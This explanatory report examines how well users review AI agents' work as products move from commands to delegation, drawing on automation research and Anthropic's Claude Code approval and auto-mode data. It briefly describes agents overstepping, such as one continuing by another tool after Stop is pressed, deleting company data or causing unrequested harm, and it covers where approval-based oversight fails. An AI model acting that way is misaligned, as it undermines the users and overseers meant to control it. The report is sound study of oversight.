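# How users review AI output as interfaces shift from commands to delegation

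## From commands to delegation, and what it means to review

For most of the history of personal computing, a program did what its user told it, one operation at a time. With many AI products, a person now states a goal in ordinary language and the software returns finished work, such as a sent message, merged code, or a booked table. The user who once did the work now has to decide whether to check it, and then do any checking.

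Review here means examining the substance of an output or action, not just clicking to accept it. Companies that sell AI systems rely on it as a safeguard. In *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Google tells users of Gemini Spark, an assistant that handles email and calendars, that their "active supervision is the most important way to protect against risk". Relying on users to notice and stop a system's errors is called end-user oversight. How well it can work depends on what users look at before an action takes effect and how many errors they catch, and interface design affects both.

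### Four arrangements, one errand

Rescheduling a dental appointment shows the differences. A patient wants to move a Tuesday morning appointment to Thursday, and the clinic has written that it has openings that day at 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. The patient has to change the calendar and tell the clinic which time to book.

In a command interface, the user specifies each operation and the software carries out only that operation. To reschedule an appointment, a patient opens the calendar, drags the appointment to Thursday at 4 p.m., opens the mail program, types a message to the clinic and presses Send. Because the patient sees the calendar entry move and writes every word of the message, checking is largely a by-product of doing the work. The patient can still make mistakes, but makes them while paying attention to the task.

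In a suggestion interface, the AI proposes text or code, and nothing takes effect until the user accepts it. For example, a mail program might draft a patient's reply to a clinic, accepting a 4 p.m. appointment. The patient can read the whole draft and rewrite or discard it before sending it. But the patient can also send it after only a glance, whereas typing the reply would have forced them to pay some attention to what it said.

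Step approval introduces an agent, an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or operating a browser. (Anthropic's 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* defines the term similarly.) The agent works towards a goal but asks permission before individual actions. The patient types the goal once. The agent reads the clinic's email, looks at the calendar, picks 4 p.m. and asks whether it may change the appointment. Once the patient agrees, it asks whether it may send the email. The patient can refuse either request, but by then the agent has already read the inbox and chosen between the two slots, because neither step needed permission. If the patient allows the calendar change but blocks the email, the calendar shows Thursday while the clinic still expects a visit on Tuesday.

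Under delegation, an agent pursues a goal without asking at each step, and the user sees the result afterwards, if at all. The patient types the same sentence and puts the phone away. Before anything takes effect, the patient has seen only the instruction. A patient who is still watching can press Stop partway through. Later, the patient may get a notice that the job is done, perhaps with a trace (the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that an agent shows its user). The patient can move the calendar entry back, but the agent has already sent the email, and the clinic may have given the Tuesday slot to someone else.

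Suppose the agent's email asked for 2 p.m. while the calendar now shows 4 p.m. Both actions succeeded, so no error message appears. This is a silent defect, an error that causes no visible failure and that only inspection or a targeted test will uncover. The patient discovers it by opening the sent message or by arriving two hours late. An AI draft in a suggestion interface or an email awaiting permission under step approval could contain the same wrong hour, but the patient would have a chance to read it before it was sent.

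### Where the idea came from

Engineers described degrees of this transfer of control long before chatbots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how operators control underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms from a distance, introduced a ten-level scale of automation. In the 2000 version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the computer offers no assistance at level 1. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Step approval sits near level 5, and delegation begins at about level 7.

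Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that a single number is too coarse to describe automation, since a machine can automate the gathering of information, its analysis, the decision and the execution to different degrees. In the dental errand, for example, the agent under step approval chooses the appointment time alone and shares only the execution with the patient.

Designers of ordinary software took up the question in 1997, when Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated it at two conferences. The transcript, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), sets out positions that people still hold. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects and every action is quick, incremental and reversible, with feedback within a tenth of a second. He wanted users to understand the display, predict the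 system's behaviour and feel in control, because he thought only then would they take responsibility for what they did with it.

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory answered that people would have to delegate, because computers now connected them to a vast and changing network, new users had little training, and there was more and more to keep track of. Maes compared an agent to a car mechanic. The car's owner does not know exactly how the mechanic will fix the engine, and does not mind as long as the work is more or less satisfactory and saves time. Kasbah, an agent from Maes's laboratory, sold second-hand goods for its owner. Someone selling a CD might tell it to ask $12, go no lower than $9 and finish within two months, and the agent then negotiated on its own. The seller controlled the sale by setting these limits beforehand and did not approve each offer.

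The mechanic comparison works best when a bad job is easy to notice. A driver can tell at once that a repair has failed if the car won't start, but a wrong meeting time in an email may go unnoticed until the day of the meeting. Shneiderman described a similar delay in a note to the published debate. A colleague had photographed the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, unaware that it focused on a narrow area in the centre of the frame. Almost all the pictures were focused on the background poster, and Shneiderman didn't find out until it was too late to retake them. Shneiderman divided the responsibility among the camera's owner for not explaining it, the person who used it, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback.

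Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the title of their debate implies. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that an agent's design must ensure both understanding and control. She thought users should be able to hand over tasks and should "never feel out of control". Shneiderman said that Maes's closing slide might have been his own. In that exchange, neither measured whether people who hand over a task go on to check it.

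Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, adapt the scale to today's systems by identifying five roles left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They compare the roles by running the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, through all five with the same model and tools.

- The operator does the research, while the agent suggests search queries and completes lines of code when called on.
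- The collaborator edits the agent's plan, splits the tasks with it and can take over its work at any time.
- The consultant can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no means of taking over directly.
- The approver hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle, such as a missing password, or needs consent to a consequential action.
- The observer gets an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

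In this scheme, the user of a command or suggestion interface is an operator. An agent that asks before every action also counts as having low autonomy, however capable it is. If an agent asks only before consequential actions, its user is an approver, and the arrangement falls between step approval and delegation.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so the developer of a very capable agent can still make it check with the user. Others have adopted their five-level scheme. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk and requires stricter controls at higher levels. However, the same level name can mean different things in different schemes. The comparison of scales in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows that an older scheme by Morris and colleagues also has a "consultant"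 level, but there the human consults the AI.

Feng and colleagues write that an agent that can do something risky after "a simple approval" from its user poses much the same risk as one that needs no approval. Asking for permission adds safety only to the extent that the user would refuse a bad request, and the paper lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver's role.

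### Delegation in current products

Products on sale in late 2026 mix the arrangements. Gemini Spark can reschedule meetings, cancel events and reply to email, so it could handle the whole dental errand. Google designed it to ask for confirmation before certain actions, including sending communications, modifying the user's data and making purchases. This is close to step approval. But users can also schedule tasks to start at a set time or after an event such as a delayed flight. Google warns that a user who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action.

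Users also need to know how to stop a task and undo its actions. Pressing Stop in the browser panel ends the web browsing, but Gemini then looks for another way to continue and may switch to a different browser or tool. To cancel the task itself, the user must press a separate Stop button in Spark's text box. To undo an action, the user follows a link from Spark's confirmation and makes the correction by hand, which can fix a calendar entry but not an email that the clinic has already read. People can also delegate such tasks by voice, as Joshi announced in *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* (2026).

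In September 2026, OpenAI went further towards standing delegation with agents it calls dots, which it says "can take on ongoing responsibilities" (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Keverenge reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026) that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working after the user closes the chat, but asks for approval before sensitive actions.

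Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has moved from step approval to delegation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the tool originally asked by default before running commands or modifying files, which led to "approval fatigue" as people stopped paying close attention. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, as *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains. A classifier now reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, letting safe ones through and blocking risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps.

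### What researchers can measure

Discussions of oversight often don't distinguish between five things a user might do: review an output, approve it, detect an error in it, edit it, or interrupt the agent. Each requires a different measurement.

The review rate is the share of outputs or actions that a user examines. It is the hardest measure to obtain because logs don't show whether the user read something. Researchers instead infer it from indirect signs, such as how long a request stayed on the screen, whether the user opened the changed file or the trace, where the user looked, or what the user says afterwards. These signs can be ambiguous, since a user who pauses for a long time before clicking may be reading carefully or may have left the screen.

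The approval rate is the share of requests that a user accepts, whether or not the user read them. It leaves out users who have switched on automatic approval, because they see no requests, even though they exercise less control than the users it includes. Anthropic therefore separately measures the share of Claude Code sessions that run on full automatic approval.

Editing is relevant mostly to drafts. Researchers compare the AI's text with what the user sent, and report how many drafts changed or by how much. An edit shows that the user looked at some of the draft, but not necessarily the part that needed correcting. For example, a user may soften the greeting and leave the wrong time in place. If a draft is unedited, the user may not have read it, or may have read it closely and found that it needed no changes.

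Anthropic measures interruptions as the share of turns that the user cuts short, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. An interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught an error. Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, and the most common, at 32%, was that the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

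The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs or dangerous actions that a reviewer catches, and it is the measure that matters most for safety. Calculating it requires knowing which items were faulty, which nobody knows in everyday use, so experimenters plant faults. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session a single permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour was of interest. Since every session contained one known danger, the detection rate was the share of testers who refused it.

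### Why an approval rate says little

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and its user should refuse 10 of them. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the requests, while a person who always clicks yes without reading would approve 100%. Their approval rates differ by only one percentage point, and mistaken refusals can hide even that difference.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate | Detection rate |
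|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses only harmless requests | 0 | 10 | 99% | 0% |
| Catches half the dangers | 5 | 25 | 97% | 50% |
| Often refuses, never the right ones | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |

The general relation is short. Let *p* be the share of requests that deserve refusal, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of harmless requests that the user refuses anyway. Then:

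approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

With *p* at 1%, raising *d* from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by one percentage point, while refusing one in fifty harmless requests lowers it by about two. So when dangerous requests are rare, the approval rate mainly reflects how often people refuse harmless ones, which they may do because they have changed their minds or prefer another method.

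The equation also has three unknowns on its right-hand side, and a product's logs don't record any of them. The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for permission prompts in Claude Code could therefore occur whether users detect problems very well or not at all. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. That may well be right, since habituation, a weakening response to a repeated prompt, would produce such a rate, but the rate alone can't establish it. Testing users with a planted command can show whether they click by reflex, at least for the people and tasks in the test.

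### Kinds of evidence

No single method captures all of this. Theory and older research on automation, much of it from aviation and industrial control, explain why people would likely check a machine less when it has usually been right, a tendency known as automation complacency. They predict the direction of this effect but not its size for someone supervising an AI agent today.

Usage logs cover enormous numbers of people doing their own work, with their own money and code at stake, but they record clicks and cannot show whether anyone read what was on the screen. It can even be hard to tell whether a human was involved. When Anthropic had Claude judge this from individual actions, manual checks found that it sometimes reported a human where there was none, so the company treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. The estimates can also be too low, because a customer's staff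 may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot observe it.

Experiments with planted errors can measure the share of errors that people catch, and changing one feature of an interface at a time can show what caused a difference. However, participants usually work on someone else's task and lose little if they miss an error. The stakes are higher in clinical field studies, which follow doctors and nurses who send AI-drafted messages to real patients. These studies show how much of each draft clinicians keep, but they can't show how many errors were sent unless someone audits the messages.

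Interviews and surveys are the best source on why people check AI output or stop checking it, but they are unreliable on how often people check, because people misjudge their own habits. A documented failure, such as an agent deleting a company's data while its user wasn't watching, shows that a particular kind of error can get past a user in practice. Such cases can't be used to calculate how often users miss errors, because nobody publishes reports of the errors that were caught in time.

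## Why checking is expected to fall: theory and older research on automation

A user who stops checking an agent's work may have reasonably decided that checking isn't worth the time, or may have stopped paying attention without deciding to. A simple cost-benefit model helps separate the two by showing how much checking would be worth doing. Older research on control rooms, flight simulators, baggage screening and web browsers describes lapses that the model doesn't fully explain.

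### What a check is worth

The inspection model treats a check as a purchase. The user pays in time and gets some protection against a loss. Let *p* be the chance that an output contains a serious error, *q* the chance that the check finds it, *L* the user's loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of checking, with *L* and *c* both in minutes. Without a check, the user can expect to lose *p* × *L* on average. With one, the average loss falls to *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*, but the user also pays *c*. So a check pays for the user when:

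*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

A check is worth at most the time it saves on average, which is the probability of a serious error, times the probability that the check finds it, times the time the error would waste. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one task out of 50, a check finds half of these errors, and each missed error wastes an hour of the user's time. The check is then worth 1/50 × 0.5 × 60 minutes, or 36 seconds. If the agent improves to one serious error in 500 tasks, the same check is worth 3.6 seconds, which is hardly enough time to open the sent message.

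Other people may also lose time because of the error. If the total loss is 6,000 minutes, a check at the lower error rate saves everyone affected a combined 6 minutes on average.

| Chance of a serious error | Loss counted | Value of a check that finds half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | User's own: 60 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 1 in 500 | User's own: 60 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| 1 in 500 | Everyone's: 6,000 minutes | 6 minutes |

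Users can also choose how closely to check. Suppose one task in 50 contains a serious error, and each one the user misses loses them an hour. A ten-second glance that finds 20% of these errors saves an average of 14.4 seconds per task, which is more time than it takes. A one-minute read that finds 80% saves 57.6 seconds, which is slightly less than it takes. A user who counts only their own time would therefore just glance at each output and miss four out of five serious errors.

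A better agent can lead to more undetected errors. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and catches half of serious errors, and each missed error wastes an hour. Checking saves time on average only if the agent makes a serious error more often than once in 90 tasks. At one error in 80 tasks, the user checks, and one task in 160 ends in an undetected error. If the agent improves to one error in 100 tasks, checking no longer saves time, so the user stops, and one task in 100 ends in an undetected error. The agent must make fewer than one error in 160 tasks before undetected errors become rarer than they were at the start.

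### When skipping a check is reasonable

By this standard, skipping a check is reasonable when serious errors are very rare, easy to fix, or so hard to spot that checking would not help. Someone who asks an agent for a list of restaurants loses little if one of them has closed.

The decision is only as good as the user's estimates, and *p* is hard to estimate from experience. An agent that makes a serious error in one task out of 50 on average still has a 36% chance of completing its first 50 tasks without one. Silent defects make the estimate worse, because the user counts them as successes. An average can also mislead, because reliability varies by task. An agent may be nearly perfect at moving calendar entries but much less reliable at deleting files, and a user who has only seen it move calendar entries may trust it with both.

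A check is also less useful after an agent has acted, because it can prevent only the losses that are still avoidable. Spending a few seconds reading an email can prevent more harm while it is a draft than after the agent has sent it.

Skipping a check can also be reasonable for the user and bad for everyone else. A programmer whose merged code exposes customer records might spend an hour fixing it, while thousands of customers have to change their passwords. If an error would take up 60 minutes of the user's time and 6,000 minutes of everyone's, and a check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing it, the check saves the user time on average only if it takes less than 3.6 seconds, but it is worth doing overall if it takes less than 6 minutes. Urging users to be careful does not change how much time the check saves them.

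Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made a similar argument about computer security. Herley argued that when people choose weak passwords and ignore warnings, their rejection of security advice is "entirely rational from an economic perspective", because the effort of following it far outweighs the direct harm they would suffer from attacks. Security experts tend to call these people lazy. If the same is true of reviewing AI output, a low review rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

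But the inspection model treats *q* as fixed, and so assumes that anyone who checks will check equally well each time. Research on automation gives several reasons to doubt this.

### Watching a machine that usually works

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) draws on earlier studies, with no new experiment, to examine what is left for people to do in an automated factory or cockpit. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge thought this job close to impossible. Vigilance experiments since 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people can stay effective for only about half an hour when watching a display on which little happens. Operators also don't monitor a machine well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants made operators write down the readings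 to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge noted that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

An operator who no longer does the work also becomes worse at judging it. Manual skill fades without practice, and rarely used knowledge is harder to recall. Operators also lose track of what the process is doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's current state. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no such preparation. In the inspection model, relying on the machine lowers *q* and raises *c*. Each check is then less useful and takes more effort, which gives the user further reason to stop checking.

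Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that extended use of agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them, and that users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. This is a position paper that relies on other people's studies for evidence.

Bainbridge also pointed out that a computer may weigh more factors, and decide faster, than any person could. The operator then can't check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at a "meta-level" whether its decisions look acceptable. If people must monitor the details, the computer has to use methods and a speed that they can follow, even when this is less efficient. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that keeps compensating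 for a fault can hide it until nobody can bring the process back under control.

### The complacency experiment

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

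After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed than participants whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people did it very well, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

Both results bear on AI agents. Delegation is attractive because the user can do something else in the meantime, and monitoring suffered when people did that. But the comparison that mattered was between steady and changing reliability, so it doesn't show that people pay less attention to a more reliable machine than to a less reliable one when both are steady.

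In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. This affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. They connected complacency to automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's advice and stop looking for evidence themselves. People may then miss a problem that the machine did not flag, or follow advice that is wrong. They also found that training and instructions did not prevent this bias. If they are right, a notice telling users to supervise an agent closely will do little.

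Some researchers doubt that poor detection shows complacency. To call monitoring inadequate, a researcher needs to know how much monitoring would have been best, given everything else the person had to do. Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, modeled this for a flight simulation with one automated task and applied the model to previously reported data. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation allocated their attention less efficiently than the model recommended. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. Whether or not complacency explains the missed failures, they are a problem for a system that relies on people for safety.

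### Rare errors are easy to miss

People can miss rare things even when they are actively looking for them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how often a target was present in a visual search. People missed 7% of targets when a target was present in half the searches, and 30% when it was present in 1% of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the previous section's example, 10 of the 1,000 requests were dangerous, which is also 1%. If the 30% miss rate carried over, a user who looked at every request would still let about three of the ten through.

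People can become even more likely to miss targets as those targets get rarer. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have also found this effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards that have become rare.

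*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises the usual explanation. People who seldom find anything become more willing to say that nothing is there, and they give up each search sooner. They also raise fewer false alarms. Someone reviewing an agent's requests would therefore refuse fewer of both the harmless and the dangerous ones, so the approval rate would rise even as the review gave less protection.

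Some of this is a sensible use of time, since the inspection model implies that it isn't worth searching long for something that is almost never there, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes experiments in which some targets were rare and others carried a higher reward. Raising the reward for rare targets helped people find them, but when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. So a person may be worse at finding a rare error even when they know it matters most.

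Researchers have also had trouble removing the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews work by Wolfe and colleagues, who tried seven changes to the task, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only change that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they had answered correctly. This raised the detection of rare targets but also produced more false alarms.

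All of these tasks involve looking for an object in a picture. It is an open question whether people miss a wrong line in a program or a wrong hour in an email in the same way. A reader of code has to notice a line and also work out what it does, and an error may look like correct code. In some laboratory searches, people caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer, so they had seen the target but responded too fast. For those errors, a chance to undo would help more than a stronger warning.

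### Warnings that people click through

Like permission prompts, browser security warnings interrupt a task so that the user can decide whether to continue. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million of these warnings in Chrome and Firefox during ordinary browsing. Some warned of malware or of phishing, in which a site tricks visitors into giving away passwords. Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser could not confirm a site's identity.

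People usually heeded the malware and phishing warnings. In the standard versions of the browsers, they clicked through 7% to 23% of them, depending on the browser and the type of warning. They clicked through SSL warnings more often, at 33.0% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. The inspection model helps explain the difference, because people have less reason to stop for a warning they have learned is usually wrong. Nearly every malware and phishing warning was correct, while many SSL warnings came from harmless mistakes in a site's set-up.

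There were also signs of habituation. In Chrome, 47% of the people who clicked through an SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds. The most common error, in which the browser did not recognise the organisation vouching for the site, made up 56% of SSL warnings. People clicked through 82% of these, half of them in about 1.7 seconds. Warnings about expired certificates were less than a third as common, and people clicked through 57% of them, taking about 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt read this as warning fatigue. The pattern fits, but they did not assign the errors at random, so an expired certificate may get more attention because the site worked the day before rather than because the warning is rarer.

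The gap between the browsers, 37 percentage points, is larger than any of these differences. Akhawe and Felt considered five explanations:

- Firefox required three clicks to get past the warning, and Chrome required one.
- Firefox's warning looked more alarming, with a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title.
- Chrome did not let people bypass warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figure left out cases in which they might have been more careful. This could account for up to 15 points.
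- Firefox remembered exceptions. Someone who turned back from one site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behaviour.
- The two browsers may have attracted different kinds of people.

A follow-up experiment separated the effect of the warning's design from other differences between the browsers. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, randomly assigned Chrome users to different versions of the warning and recorded 130,754 responses. Users clicked through the standard version 67.9% of the time and a copy of Firefox's warning 56.1% of the time. After allowing for a final confirmation window that the copy lacked, Felt and colleagues estimated that design explained between a third and a half of the gap between the browsers, so the raw comparison overstates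 its effect.

In the experiment, pictures of a policeman or a traffic light had no useful effect, and a picture of a criminal lowered the click-through rate by about one point. Requiring an extra click deterred few people, since 98% of those who made the first click also made the second. By elimination, Felt and colleagues suspected that the wording, the layout or the choice of default button made the difference. People who saw the warning repeatedly during the ten-day study clicked through it about as often as others did, which counts against rapid habituation.

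The browser research also suggests how much low stakes can distort an experiment's results. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study in which 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those who had entered their own passwords did so. The others were role-playing with invented passwords and had nothing to lose.

### Four predictions

This research suggests four predictions about people who supervise AI agents. Experimenters can test them by planting errors, as some have since done with coding agents.

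Detection of dangerous commands should fall as users approve more prompts. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands should be more likely to approve a dangerous one than someone who has approved five. A fair test has to keep the share of dangerous commands the same, because one among 50 is also rarer than one among five, and rarity could itself reduce detection. If detection still falls as prompts increase, repetition is part of the cause.

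Checking should also fall as past reliability rises. People whose agent has made no visible mistakes should catch fewer planted errors than people whose agent has made several. The inspection model, complacency and the low-prevalence effect all predict this, so finding this pattern would not show which of them is responsible. A drop in detection among people who know the stakes are high and have plenty of time would be hard to explain as an attempt to save effort.

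Seeing an AI fail should make users better at catching errors again, but only briefly. In the complacency experiment, people stayed more alert when the automation's reliability kept changing. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a short practice search with frequent targets and good feedback as a "booster shot" that protected people for a while. The benefit may also be limited to the kind of error the user saw. In the probe-trial experiments, which mixed in known targets and told people afterwards whether they had found them, the improvement depended on how often the same kind of target had appeared in the probes. A user who has just caught an agent deleting a file might therefore watch for deletions and still miss a wrong email address. Errors that users never learn about should not improve their checking.

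Finally, users' attention can be expected to shift from steps to outcomes. Bainbridge expected operators who can't follow a computer's decisions to judge only whether the results look acceptable. Checking only the results also saves time. If an agent takes 40 steps and each takes five seconds to check, checking them all takes more than three minutes, while looking at the finished work might take 20 seconds. This is reasonable for many tasks, because a wrong step often produces a visibly wrong result. But it misses harm caused by how the agent reached the result. An agent might book the right appointment after emailing the clinic the patient's entire medical history, and a patient who looks only at the calendar would find nothing wrong.

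## Records of use: what people approve, automate and merge when AI writes code

Programmers can check a coding agent's work at two points. While the agent is working, they can answer its permission prompts or interrupt it. When it has finished, someone can review its pull request, a set of proposed code changes, before the team merges it into the codebase. Both kinds of check leave records. Programming is also where people use agents most. Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls (single actions by an agent, such as running a command) on its public API, which other companies use to build on its models.

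### Automatic approval and interruptions both rise

For its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic analyzed whole sessions from Claude Code, which it can follow from start to finish because it runs the product. It also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API. It had to analyze each call separately because it has no reliable way to group API calls into sessions.

The Claude Code figures are counts from the product's logs. Anthropic grouped people who signed up after 19 September 2025 by how many sessions they had run. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 used it in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the product's automated reviewer only in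 March 2026, so when people in this study switched off the approval prompts, no classifier was checking the agent's actions instead.

The rise may partly reflect who keeps using the product. To reach 750 sessions by the time the study came out, someone who signed up in late September had to run about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automation from the start. Anthropic interprets the rise as "a steady accumulation of trust", but notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some people may just have been adjusting the product to suit them.

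For the API figures, Claude read each tool call in context and estimated how complex the task was and whether a human was involved. It found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, and the 20-point gap between them is inaccurate if Claude overestimated human involvement more on one kind of task than on the other.

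Anthropic suggests two reasons for the gap. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who grant more independence. The sample also consists of actions, so an agent that takes 200 steps counts a hundred times as much as one that takes two.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People have less reason to step in when an agent fails less often, so they may intervene less without paying less attention. Similarly, the rise in interventions among customers could come from harder tasks rather than closer watching.

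### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

The 97% approval rate for permission prompts comes from data Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic reported 93% in its earlier post about building auto mode. Neither post describes the period or the users behind its figure, so the difference may not be a trend.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. There are several likely reasons. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before any of it exists, so it is easy to change. One plan can also cover a whole task, while permission prompts can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day. And a user who rejects a plan may only want to revise part of it.

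The difference in rejection rates between plans and commands shows that people do not approve everything an agent proposes. But it does not show that they are better at catching bad plans than dangerous commands. If half of all plans needed changing, users who rejected 39 out of 100 would have let through at least 11 of the 50 bad ones. And the 3% of commands that users refuse could include every dangerous one.

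By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands (text instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A narrow rule might allow only a tool that tidies the layout of code. Some broader rules allow any Python program, which permits almost anything the user could do, including deleting files or sending data over the internet.

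Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules that are broad in this indirect way, but it does not make clear whether these are shares of all active users or of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly half of users have a very broad rule, including almost everyone who wrote any rule. If they are shares of those who wrote rules, about a quarter of all users have one.

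Clicking "don't ask again" has a similar effect. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either done this for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permissions, and 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the requests that users still see. Users approve nearly all of these, even though narrow rules would remove mostly harmless commands and should leave a riskier mix. They do so either by reflex or because the agent very rarely asks to do anything harmful.

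### When the default changes

The switch to auto mode in August 2026 and its extension to other apps in late October applied only to new sessions. In August, Anthropic let people who had pinned a different setting keep it. Auto mode stayed optional for large companies and API customers, but Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month.

These changes make later logs harder to interpret. Before August, people had to choose to let Claude Code run without asking for approval. Afterwards, many could have it run this way without making any choice, so a further rise in unattended sessions would be weak evidence of growing trust. The people who still see prompts will also be an unusual group, since many will have deliberately kept manual approval.

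Smaller design choices can have the same effect. On the support forum for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, Paul_Boudreaux complained in *Run mode not respected* about a checkbox labelled "Enable Auto-review". Cursor ticked the box by default, so clicking Run on a single command also switched the user to automated review for later ones. A reply on behalf of Cursor called the box "an intentional nudge" and accepted that it was not clear enough about consent. A log of users' settings would not distinguish users who wanted automated review from those who didn't notice the box was ticked.

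### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under the two arrangements, which approval rates don't measure. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for severity, and deleting rows from a live database scored 7.

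Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions had a higher rate of such harm at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

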